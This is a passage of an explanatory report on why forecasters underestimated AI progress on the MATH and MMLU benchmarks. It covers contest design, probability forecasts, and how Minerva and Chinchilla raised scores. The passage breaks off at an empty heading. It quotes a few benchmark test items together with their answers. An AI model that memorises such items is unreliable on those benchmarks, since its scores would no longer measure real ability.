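# Why Forecasters Were Surprised by AI Progress on MATH and MMLU, and Whether Smooth Progress Is Predictable

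## What are MATH and MMLU, and what does it mean to forecast a score on them?

MATH and MMLU are benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, and co-authors released MMLU in September 2020 and MATH in March 2021. They built both to test language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of both benchmarks, opened a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. By the first deadline, in June 2022, the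 best scores on both benchmarks were far above the predictions.

### The MATH problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American contests, with 5,000 of them reserved for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. Two yellow marbles make one pair, and choosing two different colours out of four gives six more, so the answer is 7. Most of the problems need some small idea like this and can't be solved by a standard classroom method alone.

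MATH problems don't come with answer options, so a blind guess is rarely right. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number and ignoring stray spaces or missing units. Only the final answer counts, so a solution can earn full credit even if its reasoning is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues print one such solution by GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in which the inequalities make no sense but the boxed answer is correct.

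Human performance on MATH is usually given as 40% to 90%, a range based on six university students. Each got 20 random problems, one hour, and no calculator. A computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics solved 8. Two participants solved 18, one of them a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who made only small arithmetic errors. Planned Obsolescence, a blog that discusses the forecasts, calls the six "computer science undergraduates", but the original paper describes them as university students and one as a PhD student. The range is rough. On a 20-problem test, someone who can solve 40% of such problems will often score anywhere from 30% to 50% by chance. An expert with enough time could in principle score above 90%, and even get everything right.

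By comparison, the best AI result in mid-2021 was 6.9%. It came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained further on millions of mathematics exercises and on MATH's own training problems. GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, had 175 billion parameters but scored 5.2% when given eight sample problems with their answers. Even on the easiest level, the GPT-2 model solved only about 15% of problems. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that scores were rising very slowly with model size.

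### The MMLU questions

MMLU is broader than MATH, and much of it tests knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 questions that students collected from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one high-school statistics question, Jonathan's exam score of 80 puts him at the 90th percentile, meaning that about 90% of the class scored lower. The teacher then adds five points to everybody's score, and the test-taker must choose whether Jonathan is now at the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile. The answer is the 90th, because adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change the ranking.

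Every question has four options. In the original test of GPT-3, the researchers showed the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question. They counted as its answer whichever letter from A to D the model assigned the highest probability. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

Random guessing therefore earns 25%, which makes MMLU percentages easy to misread. Suppose a system can answer a fraction *k* of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a system that scores 43.9% can answer only about a quarter of the questions without guessing. Real models' answers don't divide so neatly into correct answers and random guesses, but scores below 25% are rare on MMLU and not on MATH.

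Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8% without having experts take the test. They used the 95th-percentile score on the exams the questions came from, such as about 87% for medical licensing, and made an educated guess where no such score existed. The estimate represents a group of strong specialists, one for each subject, and no single person would come near it across all 57 subjects.

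The highest achievable score on MMLU is also uncertain. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) documents questions that lack necessary context and answer keys that name the wrong option, so even a system with perfect knowledge would lose marks. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found that developers often produce their MMLU scores in inconsistent ways, which makes a gap of a point or two between companies' models hard to interpret.

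Sources use different figures for the MMLU record in mid-2021. GPT-3 scored 43.9% "few-shot", meaning that it was given only a few solved examples. UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned (trained further) on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. The official leaderboard, which Ecosyste.ms' *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* reproduces, also lists a fine-tuned GPT-3 at 53.9%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, uses 43.9% as its point of comparison, and Planned Obsolescence uses the same figure, rounded. That figure is sensible for comparing few-shot models, but it is lower than the actual record, so using it as the record makes any forecast improvement look up to ten points larger than it was.

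The contest excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data, which may disqualify the highest score, the fine-tuned GPT-3's 53.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues used some of MMLU's questions when fine-tuning several smaller models, and they may have done the same with GPT-3, so 48.9% is the safer baseline.

### What counts as a record

Steinhardt's contest did not ask how good AI would be at mathematics. It asked for the record score: the highest accuracy that any eligible system had achieved by 30 June of a given year, according to a published paper or an official announcement from an industry laboratory. The developer did not have to release the system. On MATH a model could write out its working before answering and could train on anything except the test problems. In symbols, if system *i* has score *s*ᵢ and its makers publish on date *t*ᵢ, the record at date *T* is

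R(*T*) = max { *s*ᵢ : system *i* is eligible and *t*ᵢ ≤ *T* }.

A record defined this way can never fall. It stays flat until someone publishes a higher score, and a flat stretch may mean that the problem is hard or that nobody has tried, so a forecaster has to consider both. Suppose a forecaster believes that a new method has a 60% chance of reaching 40% on MATH if a well-funded team tries it, and that there is a 50% chance such a team will try it and publish in time. If no other route to that score is plausible, the probability that the record reaches 40% is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can still give different forecasts because they disagree about what a few laboratories will work on this year.

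Timing can matter just as much. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, notes that the result settling the first MATH question came out on the day of the deadline, apparently by coincidence. If it had come out a day later, the official record would have been far lower, even though the same system already existed.

Forecasters also need to know which results count. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a technique that added about ten points on MATH but did not count, because its developers had trained it on data the rules did not allow. Some promising ways of raising MMLU scores didn't count either, since nobody had formally documented the gains. In the comments, one reader brought up a score of 84.3% on MATH by a version of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, that could run code. Another commenter, who had helped to collect the human scores, objected that the questions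 assumed no calculator, because on many contest problems a computer can simply try a thousand candidate answers. That objection seems fair if the aim is to measure problem-solving, but the reason for banning a calculator is less obvious if the aim is to know what AI systems can get done.

### Forecasts as probabilities

A single number is a poor forecast because readers can't tell from it how surprised the forecaster would be by a different result. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest therefore submitted forecast distributions, which spread probability over all the possible outcomes. Suppose the record on some benchmark is 30%, and a forecaster named Ana is forecasting what it will be next June.

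| Score | Ana's probability that the record will be below it |
|---|---|
| 32% | 5% |
| 36% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 46% | 75% |
| 60% | 95% |

Ana's median is 40%, meaning she thinks the record is as likely to end up above that as below it. The scores in the table are percentiles of her distribution, so 46% is her 75th percentile. Her 90% credible interval, the range she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, runs from 32% to 60%. It extends further above the median than below it, which makes sense because a record cannot fall but could rise sharply. A record of 46% would be a little above her median but consistent with her forecast, whereas she gave less than a 5% chance to a record of 70% or higher.

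Even so, one such miss does not prove that Ana is a bad forecaster, because one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% interval. Her calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often things happen, can be checked over many questions. For example, about a quarter of the events she calls 25% likely should occur. Most beginners are poorly calibrated because they are too confident, and Steinhardt observes that they underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. But calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster who gave every benchmark the same broad distribution, copied from the average history of past benchmarks, might be well calibrated without providing any information specific to one benchmark.

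Contest organisers deal with this by paying according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The simplest is the Brier score. Ana gives a probability *q* that the record will reach at least 46%, and her penalty is the squared distance between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose she believes the probability is 25%. Reporting 25% gives her the lowest expected penalty, 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. Reporting either 0% or 50% would raise it to 0.25. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, she would expect to lose 0.375 by reporting 25% and only 0.25 by reporting 0%. The rule would then reward her for leaving out information about unlikely outcomes, which a forecast of AI progress needs.

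### Continuous and predictable

People who argue about AI progress often conflate two claims, that progress is continuous and that it is predictable. Progress is continuous on a given measure if it makes no large jumps relative to its earlier trend. Any record of progress moves in steps, so deciding which jumps count as large takes judgment, and the answer can depend on the measure chosen.

The original MMLU results show how. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, and the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. On two older language benchmarks the smaller models already did much better than chance, and scores rose more steadily with size. So one family of models improved gradually on some tests and abruptly on another. (The abruptness is itself uncertain. Nobody tested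 a GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the climb in that gap might have been gentle.)

In this report, an outcome was predictable if forecasts made in advance gave it substantial probability. You can't tell whether they did from the finished curve alone. Suppose the record score Ana is forecasting rises from 30% to 66% over a year, by three points each month. The plotted curve is a straight line, but the final score is above Ana's 95th percentile because she expected slower progress.

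Whether an outcome was predictable also depends on whose beliefs are considered and when they held them. In December 2021, Barnett (2021) posted *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where forecasters estimated what the record would be at the start of 2025. The crowd's final estimate was 95% and the answer was 94.8%. Forecasters could revise their estimates for three years as results came in, which makes the close match less impressive. In a more extreme case, a commenter on Steinhardt's second review who took part in two forecasting contests reports having stayed out of the MMLU question. This person had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did, while the other contestants still had to forecast it.

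## What did forecasters predict in 2021, and what happened?

In September 2021, the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected the MATH record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by the following June. It rose to 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the record reached 67.5%. Both scores were outside the ranges they had thought likely. The contest's prizes were small, and its platform limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. These flaws may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but they explain very little of the miss on MATH.

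### The contest on Hypermind

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and accepted entries until the end of September 2021. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered two computer vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in short videos. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether a model can correctly classify small photographs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it.

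Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four deadlines from June 2022 to June 2025, with more money for the later ones. Two more questions, on how much computing power different countries and organisations would use, brought the total to $30,000. Only $3,000 of that was for 2022. If the organisers split it evenly among the questions, the 2022 MATH question had $500 in prizes. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout on it would have been seven or eight dollars per person.

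Steinhardt described the contestants as professional forecasters, people who combine past rates of change, current trends and expert opinion into probabilities. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, a term for generalists with a proven record of accuracy across many subjects. That label is probably too generous, because anyone could sign up. The prize pool was fixed, which gave contestants a reason to keep their reasoning private. Few explained their forecasts on the site, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that he was curious how they had reached them.

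### The forecasts and the outcomes

The forecasts below all date from 2021. Contestants could enter new forecasts for the later deadlines after seeing the 2022 results, but those are weaker evidence of what people expected before the surprise.

| Benchmark | Deadline | Forecast made in 2021 | Record at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
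| MATH | June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2025 | 52% | about 98% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU | June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% |
| Something Something v2 | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes for 2022 and 2023 come from Steinhardt, while those for 2024 and 2025 are less official. Metaculus put the contest's later questions to its users in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Both questions closed on 29 June 2025, and Metaculus lists both as still awaiting an official answer.

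A record can't fall, so the record on MATH was at least 69.6% in June 2024, more than double the forecast of 31%. Barnett's separate question on Metaculus resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025. By the June 2025 deadline, OpenAI had released two small models that scored higher. Its published results, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/simple-evals*, give 97.9% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, and Codesota's *o4-mini (high)* lists 98.2% for its successor, o4-mini. These scores may come from a sample of 500 MATH problems, which laboratories often used by then instead of the full test. With 500 problems, chance would move a score like this by about a percentage point, which is tiny compared with the gap from the 52% forecast.

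By the same reasoning, the MMLU record was at least 86.4% in June 2024. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 86.9%, so the record was at least that high in June 2025. By then, MMLU scores had little room to improve, given that some questions are faulty and experts are estimated to score 89.8%.

Forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by 5.8 points by 2022, but it rose by 43.4, about seven and a half times as much. They expected the MMLU record to rise by 8.2 points from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, and it rose by 18.6, a little more than twice as much. The 2021 forecasts for MMLU were about 10 points too low for June 2022 and 23 points too low for June 2023.

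Although early MATH scores were poor, the forecasters expected progress to speed up. Their forecasts rose by about 6 points in the first year, 8 in the second, 10 in the third and 21 in the fourth. They predicted a score of 52% for 2025, but AI systems came close to that in 2022, three years earlier.

MMLU scores passed the forecasts almost at once. DeepMind published Gopher's score of 60.0% on 8 December 2021, ten weeks after the contest closed, according to the dated list of results in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). Forecasters had expected 57.1% for June 2022. In March 2022 DeepMind released Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on much more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported its MMLU score as 67.6% in one place and 67.5% in another. They compared it with the contest's forecasts, which they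 attribute to 73 forecasters, and pointed out that it beat the forecast for June 2023, which was still fifteen months away.

The forecasts for the two vision benchmarks were much more accurate. Performance on Something Something v2 was 2.3 points higher than forecast, and performance on adversarial CIFAR-10 was 3.8 points lower. The contestants made large errors only on the two benchmarks where language models set the records.

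Steinhardt found the CIFAR-10 result worrying because CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four benchmarks that measured something like safety, and the only one on which progress fell short of the forecast. He stated this concern cautiously, and a gap of 3.8 points on one test is limited evidence for it. The result does show that forecasters could also overestimate progress.

### Why both forecasts failed as distributions

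The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU were both above the crowd's 90% credible intervals, far into the tails of its forecasts. Planned Obsolescence reports that forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. The vision results were towards the edges of the crowd's distributions, but the crowd had given such results some real probability.

Missing on both benchmarks isn't by itself strong evidence that the forecasters were poorly calibrated, because better language models tend to raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. If progress on the two were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss with both 90% intervals about 1% of the time. In the extreme case where a miss on one always came with a miss on the other, the chance would be 10%.

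The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence. Suppose the crowd's distribution for June 2022 was a bell curve centred on 12.7%, with a 5% chance of a score above 20%. If the forecasters really thought such a score extremely unlikely, they would have given it less than 5%. The curve's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, would be about 4.4 points. The actual score of 50.3% would then be more than eight standard deviations above the centre, which someone who believed in that curve would treat as impossible.

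A forecaster could have done far better with nearly the same median. Suppose she had given an 85% chance to a slow year, with a score around 12%, and a 15% chance to a serious attempt raising the record to between 25% and 75%, with every score in that range equally likely. Her median would still be in the low teens, but her 95th percentile would be about 58%, so her 90% interval would include the actual result.

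To allow for such an attempt, she would have given a 7.5% chance to a score of 50% or more. If the record had stayed below 50%, her Brier penalty for that forecast would have been 0.075², or less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who gave it no chance would have avoided that penalty in a slow year, but received the maximum penalty of 1 when the record did pass 50%.

The longer-range forecasts were narrow too. For June 2025, the crowd's median forecast on MATH was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%, even though that date was nearly four years away and the best system so far had scored 6.9%. When Steinhardt published the range, he suspected that the contest's software had made it too narrow.

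### Did the contest exaggerate the surprise?

Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation a contestant could enter, and the cap varied by question. The software also gave contestants little control over a distribution's shape, which made it hard to combine a low central guess with a long tail of high scores, as forecasts of benchmark records require. A contestant commenting on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* remembers the cap severely limiting some forecasts. This person also guesses that less informed contestants forecast lower scores because the platform plotted the current scores beside the questions.

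The best evidence about the cap comes from Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on other platforms, who published his entries during the contest, before anyone knew the results. He complained about the cap, writing that he wanted to make all his forecasts substantially wider, and told readers to look mainly at his medians. But his medians were no better, because he expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU.

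After the 2022 results, Steinhardt argued that the cap was not to blame. He said that Lifland, a skilled forecaster who had not complained about the cap on the MATH question, had missed by even more than the crowd. Lifland replied that Steinhardt had shown the graph for a different question, though he admitted that the correct graph made his forecast look hardly any better. He had not reached the cap when forecasting MATH for 2022. With better software he would have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

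He was less sure about MMLU. In his 2021 notes, he asked why the maximum standard deviation was so low. He put the chance at about 40% that a wider limit would have brought the 2022 outcome inside his own 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's. These are guesses about what he would have entered a year earlier, and people usually judge their past selves generously. Still, his guesses seem about right given the size of the misses. A somewhat wider distribution centred on 57.1% could have reached the actual MMLU score of 67.5%, but a MATH forecast centred on 12.7% would have needed a completely different shape to reach 50.3%.

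Lifland's ranking shows how widely contestants shared the error. Despite missing badly on two questions, he finished 70th of 146 for 2022, slightly better than average. (The ranking has about twice as many people as Steinhardt's count of participants, perhaps because it includes some who joined later or answered only a few questions.)

The timing of the MATH result is a more serious problem for the 2022 comparison. The result came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google announced on the last day that counted. If the announcement had come a day later, the official outcome would have been about 7%, Steinhardt's figure for the previous record, and the contestants would have looked slightly too optimistic.

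But that day doesn't affect the later deadlines. Even if Minerva had come out six months later, its score would have counted for June 2023, and it was more than twice the 21% that forecasters had expected by then. Timing wasn't an issue for MMLU, because Chinchilla's score came out three months before the deadline.

The contestants may not have tried very hard, since seven or eight dollars is little incentive to research language models. Steinhardt could partly check this because he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. That was half the total prize money on Hypermind for one benchmark over four years. Samotsvety predicted the MATH record for 2026 using Elicit, a tool that let it enter any distribution.

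Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher record that year. Samotsvety's forecast was also lower than the crowd's, despite more money and better software. Hypermind's median for 2025 was 52%, which was above Samotsvety's 75th percentile for 2026.

This check is imperfect because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may share some assumptions. Steinhardt also had to infer how Samotsvety would have done on the 2022 question. He presumed that 50.3% would have been much further into the tail of a forecast for that year. That seems safe, since the group thought that score fairly unlikely even with four more years of progress.

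In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants again underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, which low effort on Hypermind also can't explain.

### What AI researchers expected

The crowd did better than Steinhardt, who organised the contest. He didn't register a forecast of his own in 2021, but he published his reaction to the crowd's. He had expected MATH to stay hard in the near future, and the prediction of 52% by 2025 astonished him. He wrote that he was "not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%". He said he would be impressed by a system that solved half the problems and very impressed by one that solved 80%. If the crowd's trend continued, the best score would reach 80% by about 2028, which seemed wild to him. The best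 score actually reached 80% by the start of 2025 at the latest.

Steinhardt assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, so he raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years. Lifland thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much, given that anyone could enter the contest. Steinhardt was right to raise his expectations, but he should have raised them well above the crowd's forecasts.

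Steinhardt has also argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have forecast even less accurately than he did. He believed he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought the difference was larger. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were far too hard for AI systems. Steinhardt had worried about this himself. If he was right about his colleagues, their forecasts would have been less accurate than both his and the crowd's, since the crowd had expected faster progress than he did.

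He used this to answer the objection that the contestants lacked skill. If researchers would have made worse forecasts, the contestants can't have been missing something obvious to people in the field. The comparison with Steinhardt is fairly solid, because he published his reaction well before the results. The claim about other researchers is anecdotal, since it depends on one researcher's impression of his colleagues and a remark or two about a dataset. Planned Obsolescence found no similar advance predictions by other machine learning researchers.

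Steinhardt later gave a reason to be careful with the claim, explaining in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the expert views he'd had in mind came from informal hallway conversations. Experts who later wrote down probabilities, with a small reward for accuracy, did better than he had expected. Few people asked researchers for probabilities in 2021, and a researcher who called a benchmark hopeless in conversation might well have given it a one-in-ten chance if asked for a number.

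## Where did the sudden gains come from?

Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH by combining a very large general language model, further training on mathematical text, solutions written out step by step, and a vote over many attempts at each problem. Each ingredient had already appeared in print, but nobody had published a MATH result that used all of them. The record therefore stayed flat for almost sixteen months, then jumped when Minerva was released. MMLU scores climbed in smaller steps because the large laboratories tended to publish an MMLU score with each new general-purpose model.

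### How Minerva worked

Google researchers built Minerva from PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had introduced in April 2022 in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they continued PaLM's training on a new collection of text, 95% of it mathematical. Half of the mathematical text came from research papers and half from web pages that contained formulas. The training task was still to predict how the text continues.

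Web pages store formulas in special code, which the programs that clean up pages for training often remove. A model trained on the cleaned pages may get the words around an equation but not the equation. The Minerva team kept the code, so its training data included complete formulas such as E = mc². The mathematical part of the data held 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens, less than one full pass.

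The researchers tested the model by showing it four MATH problems with worked solutions, followed by a new problem. The model continued the pattern by writing out a solution and then a final answer. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, can help because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. Writing out the steps of a long problem lets the model do more calculation before it answers and use intermediate results in later steps.

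The last ingredient was majority voting. The researchers had the model attempt each problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and submitted the most common final answer. Suppose that on the problem about Tom's marbles, a model gives the correct answer, 7, in 40% of its attempts. In another 15%, it leaves out the pair of yellow marbles and answers 6, and its other answers are scattered over many numbers. In 64 attempts, 7 gets about 26 votes and 6 gets about 10, so the vote is almost always right. If the model answered 6 more often than 7, the vote would almost always be wrong.

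Voting works without an answer key, but it takes a lot of computing power. The team generated 64 attempts per problem with the largest model and 256 with each smaller one.

### What each ingredient contributed

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested all three sizes of PaLM before and after the mathematical training, so we can estimate how much model size and the training each contributed to the gains.

| Parameters | PaLM, one attempt | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
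|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Without the mathematical training, the largest PaLM scored 8.8%, only 1.9 points above the record set by a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The training added 24.8 points, and voting added another 16.7.

These shares depend on the order in which the ingredients are added. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters raised PaLM's score by 7.3 points, but raised the score of Minerva with voting by 24.9 points. The ingredients strengthened each other, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the 50.3% came from size. Mathematical training raised the smallest model's score the most proportionally, by a factor of more than nine.

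Even that smallest Minerva, with one attempt per problem, scored 14.1%, above the 12.7% that forecasters had expected for June 2022. The team used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, which raised the score slightly. Without the software it scored 13.3%, still above the forecast. With voting it scored 25.4%, more than forecasters had expected for June 2023.

The table doesn't isolate the contribution of the written-out reasoning, because the team did not report Minerva's score without it. Earlier, when Hendrycks and colleagues had their GPT-2 model write out full solutions to MATH problems, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution. That explanation fits how errors compound over many steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing ten steps without a mistake from 11% to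 60%.

Size probably mattered here too. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that, on mathematical word problems, writing out the reasoning worked better than answering immediately only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. GPT-2 was far smaller, but so was the smallest Minerva, which wrote out its solutions and still scored 14.1%. Wei and colleagues caution that such thresholds may be lower for models trained on better data, and Minerva's mathematical training may have lowered this one.

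Training on MATH's own practice problems helped much less than training on a broad range of mathematical text. The practice problems raised the smallest PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6% at best. The smallest Minerva's score fell slightly after the same training.

### Had Minerva seen the answers?

MATH had been public for about ten months when the team collected web pages for training in January 2022, so Minerva could have memorised some solutions. The researchers checked for this in three ways, using the 62-billion-parameter model. They took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the votes agreed most, searched the training pages for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained any of the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, and found no clear drop in accuracy. Finally, they threw out attempts that closely resembled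 the official solutions and counted the votes again, which made little difference.

The first two checks covered few problems, and some MATH problems appear online, so a little memorisation is possible. But only very widespread memorisation could explain a 43-point rise, and these checks would probably have detected it.

The team also read the model's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. MATH gives credit for such answers, so Minerva's score overstates how many problems it solved with sound reasoning. The comparison with the old record is still fair because GPT-2 was graded the same way.

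### A gradual rise behind a sudden record

In every column of the Minerva table, scores rise with each increase in model size instead of staying flat and then jumping. The mistakes changed gradually as well. Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the two smaller Minerva models on problems where both had a clear favourite answer and only one model was right. The 62-billion-parameter model was right on 201 of these problems and the 8-billion-parameter model on 15. Most of the smaller model's mistakes on the 201 were errors of reasoning or calculation, and the larger model made fewer such errors.

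If Google had published each result in the table separately, from lowest to highest, the record would have risen from 6.9% to 8.8%, 14.1%, 25.4%, 27.6%, 33.6%, 43.4% and finally 50.3%, with no step larger than 11.3 points. Public progress would have looked far less abrupt, even with the same models and the same final score.

A benchmark's public record can be lower than the achievable score, but never higher. The achievable score is the highest that somebody could have obtained by a given date with the models and methods that already existed. The gap between the two grows when nobody runs the right test or publishes the result, and a single announcement can then close much of it.

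Even before Minerva, a publicly available model could score far above the published record on MATH. The Minerva team gave the same four worked examples to davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available model, and it scored 19.1% with one attempt per problem. An outsider could have nearly tripled the record and beaten the forecast for June 2022 by running the test and publishing the score.

Few laboratories seem to have been trying to raise the record on MATH. GPT-2 still held it in June 2022, when the largest language models had more than 500 billion parameters. DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks, including all 57 subjects in MMLU, but not on MATH. The flat stretch in the MATH record is therefore weak evidence of how fast the underlying technology was improving.

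### The steadier rise on MMLU

MMLU had more frequent results. The table below leaves out UnifiedQA and the fine-tuned GPT-3, whose scores fell between those of GPT-3 and Gopher.

| Model | MMLU score published | Score | Main known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | September 2020 | 43.9% | starting point |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60.0% | larger model, different training text |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 67.5% | smaller model, much more text |
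| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | 75.2% | PaLM with further training on instructions |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | not disclosed by OpenAI |

MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points in two and a half years, about as much as the MATH record rose in one day. They rose by an average of about 1.4 points a month, though the pace varied from roughly one point a month to more than two.

Gopher's gains were largest in subjects that depend on knowledge. According to *Scaling Language Models*, it scored 64.0% on professional medicine, up from 35.8% for the best earlier language model. On high-school mathematics it scored 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing. The paper concluded that size alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical reasoning. PaLM's result on MATH later supported this conclusion, since PaLM scored only 8.8% with almost twice as many parameters as Gopher.

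The next improvement didn't require more computation. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of computation must halve its training text if it doubles the size of its model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better.

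They estimated the balance in three ways. One was to train models of several sizes for different lengths of time and find which size had the lowest loss at each level of computing power. Another was to fix the computing power at nine levels and vary the size at each. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, so the best size lay at the bottom of a valley. They also fitted a formula to all the results:

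L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

*E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with *N* is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the term with *D* is the added loss from having too little text. For a fixed amount of computing power, the loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*ᵅ equals β*B*/*D*ᵝ. At that point, a small percentage increase in model size would reduce the loss by as much as the same percentage increase in text, so increasing one at the expense of the other would not help.

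All three methods implied that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a laboratory should use a model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. An influential 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text for the same increase. Laboratories had broadly followed that approach, building larger and larger models while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

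Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team scheduled training. Developers gradually reduce how much a model's parameters change at each training step, and a model does best if this reduction ends when training does. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through. As a result, they underestimated how well models could do with less text, which distorted their estimate of the best balance between model size and amount of text.

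DeepMind tested its new rule with Chinchilla, using about the same computing power as for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Other differences may also have affected the score. The team made small changes to the training procedure and to how the model split text into tokens, and the additional text may have contained more of the test questions. Still, the improvement was broad, and the team had predicted from much smaller models that this design would work better.

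The best published score on MMLU could also lag behind the achievable score. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher to December 2020, a year before the company published it. If that is when training finished, a model that could beat the contestants' forecast for June 2022 existed eight months before the contest opened.

In mid-2022, Minerva with voting scored 75.0% on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, compared with 54.9% for Chinchilla. These subjects make up a third of the benchmark. A system that sent those questions to Minerva and the rest to Chinchilla would have scored about 74%, close to the 75.2% that Flan-PaLM reached that October.

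### Which series was smooth?

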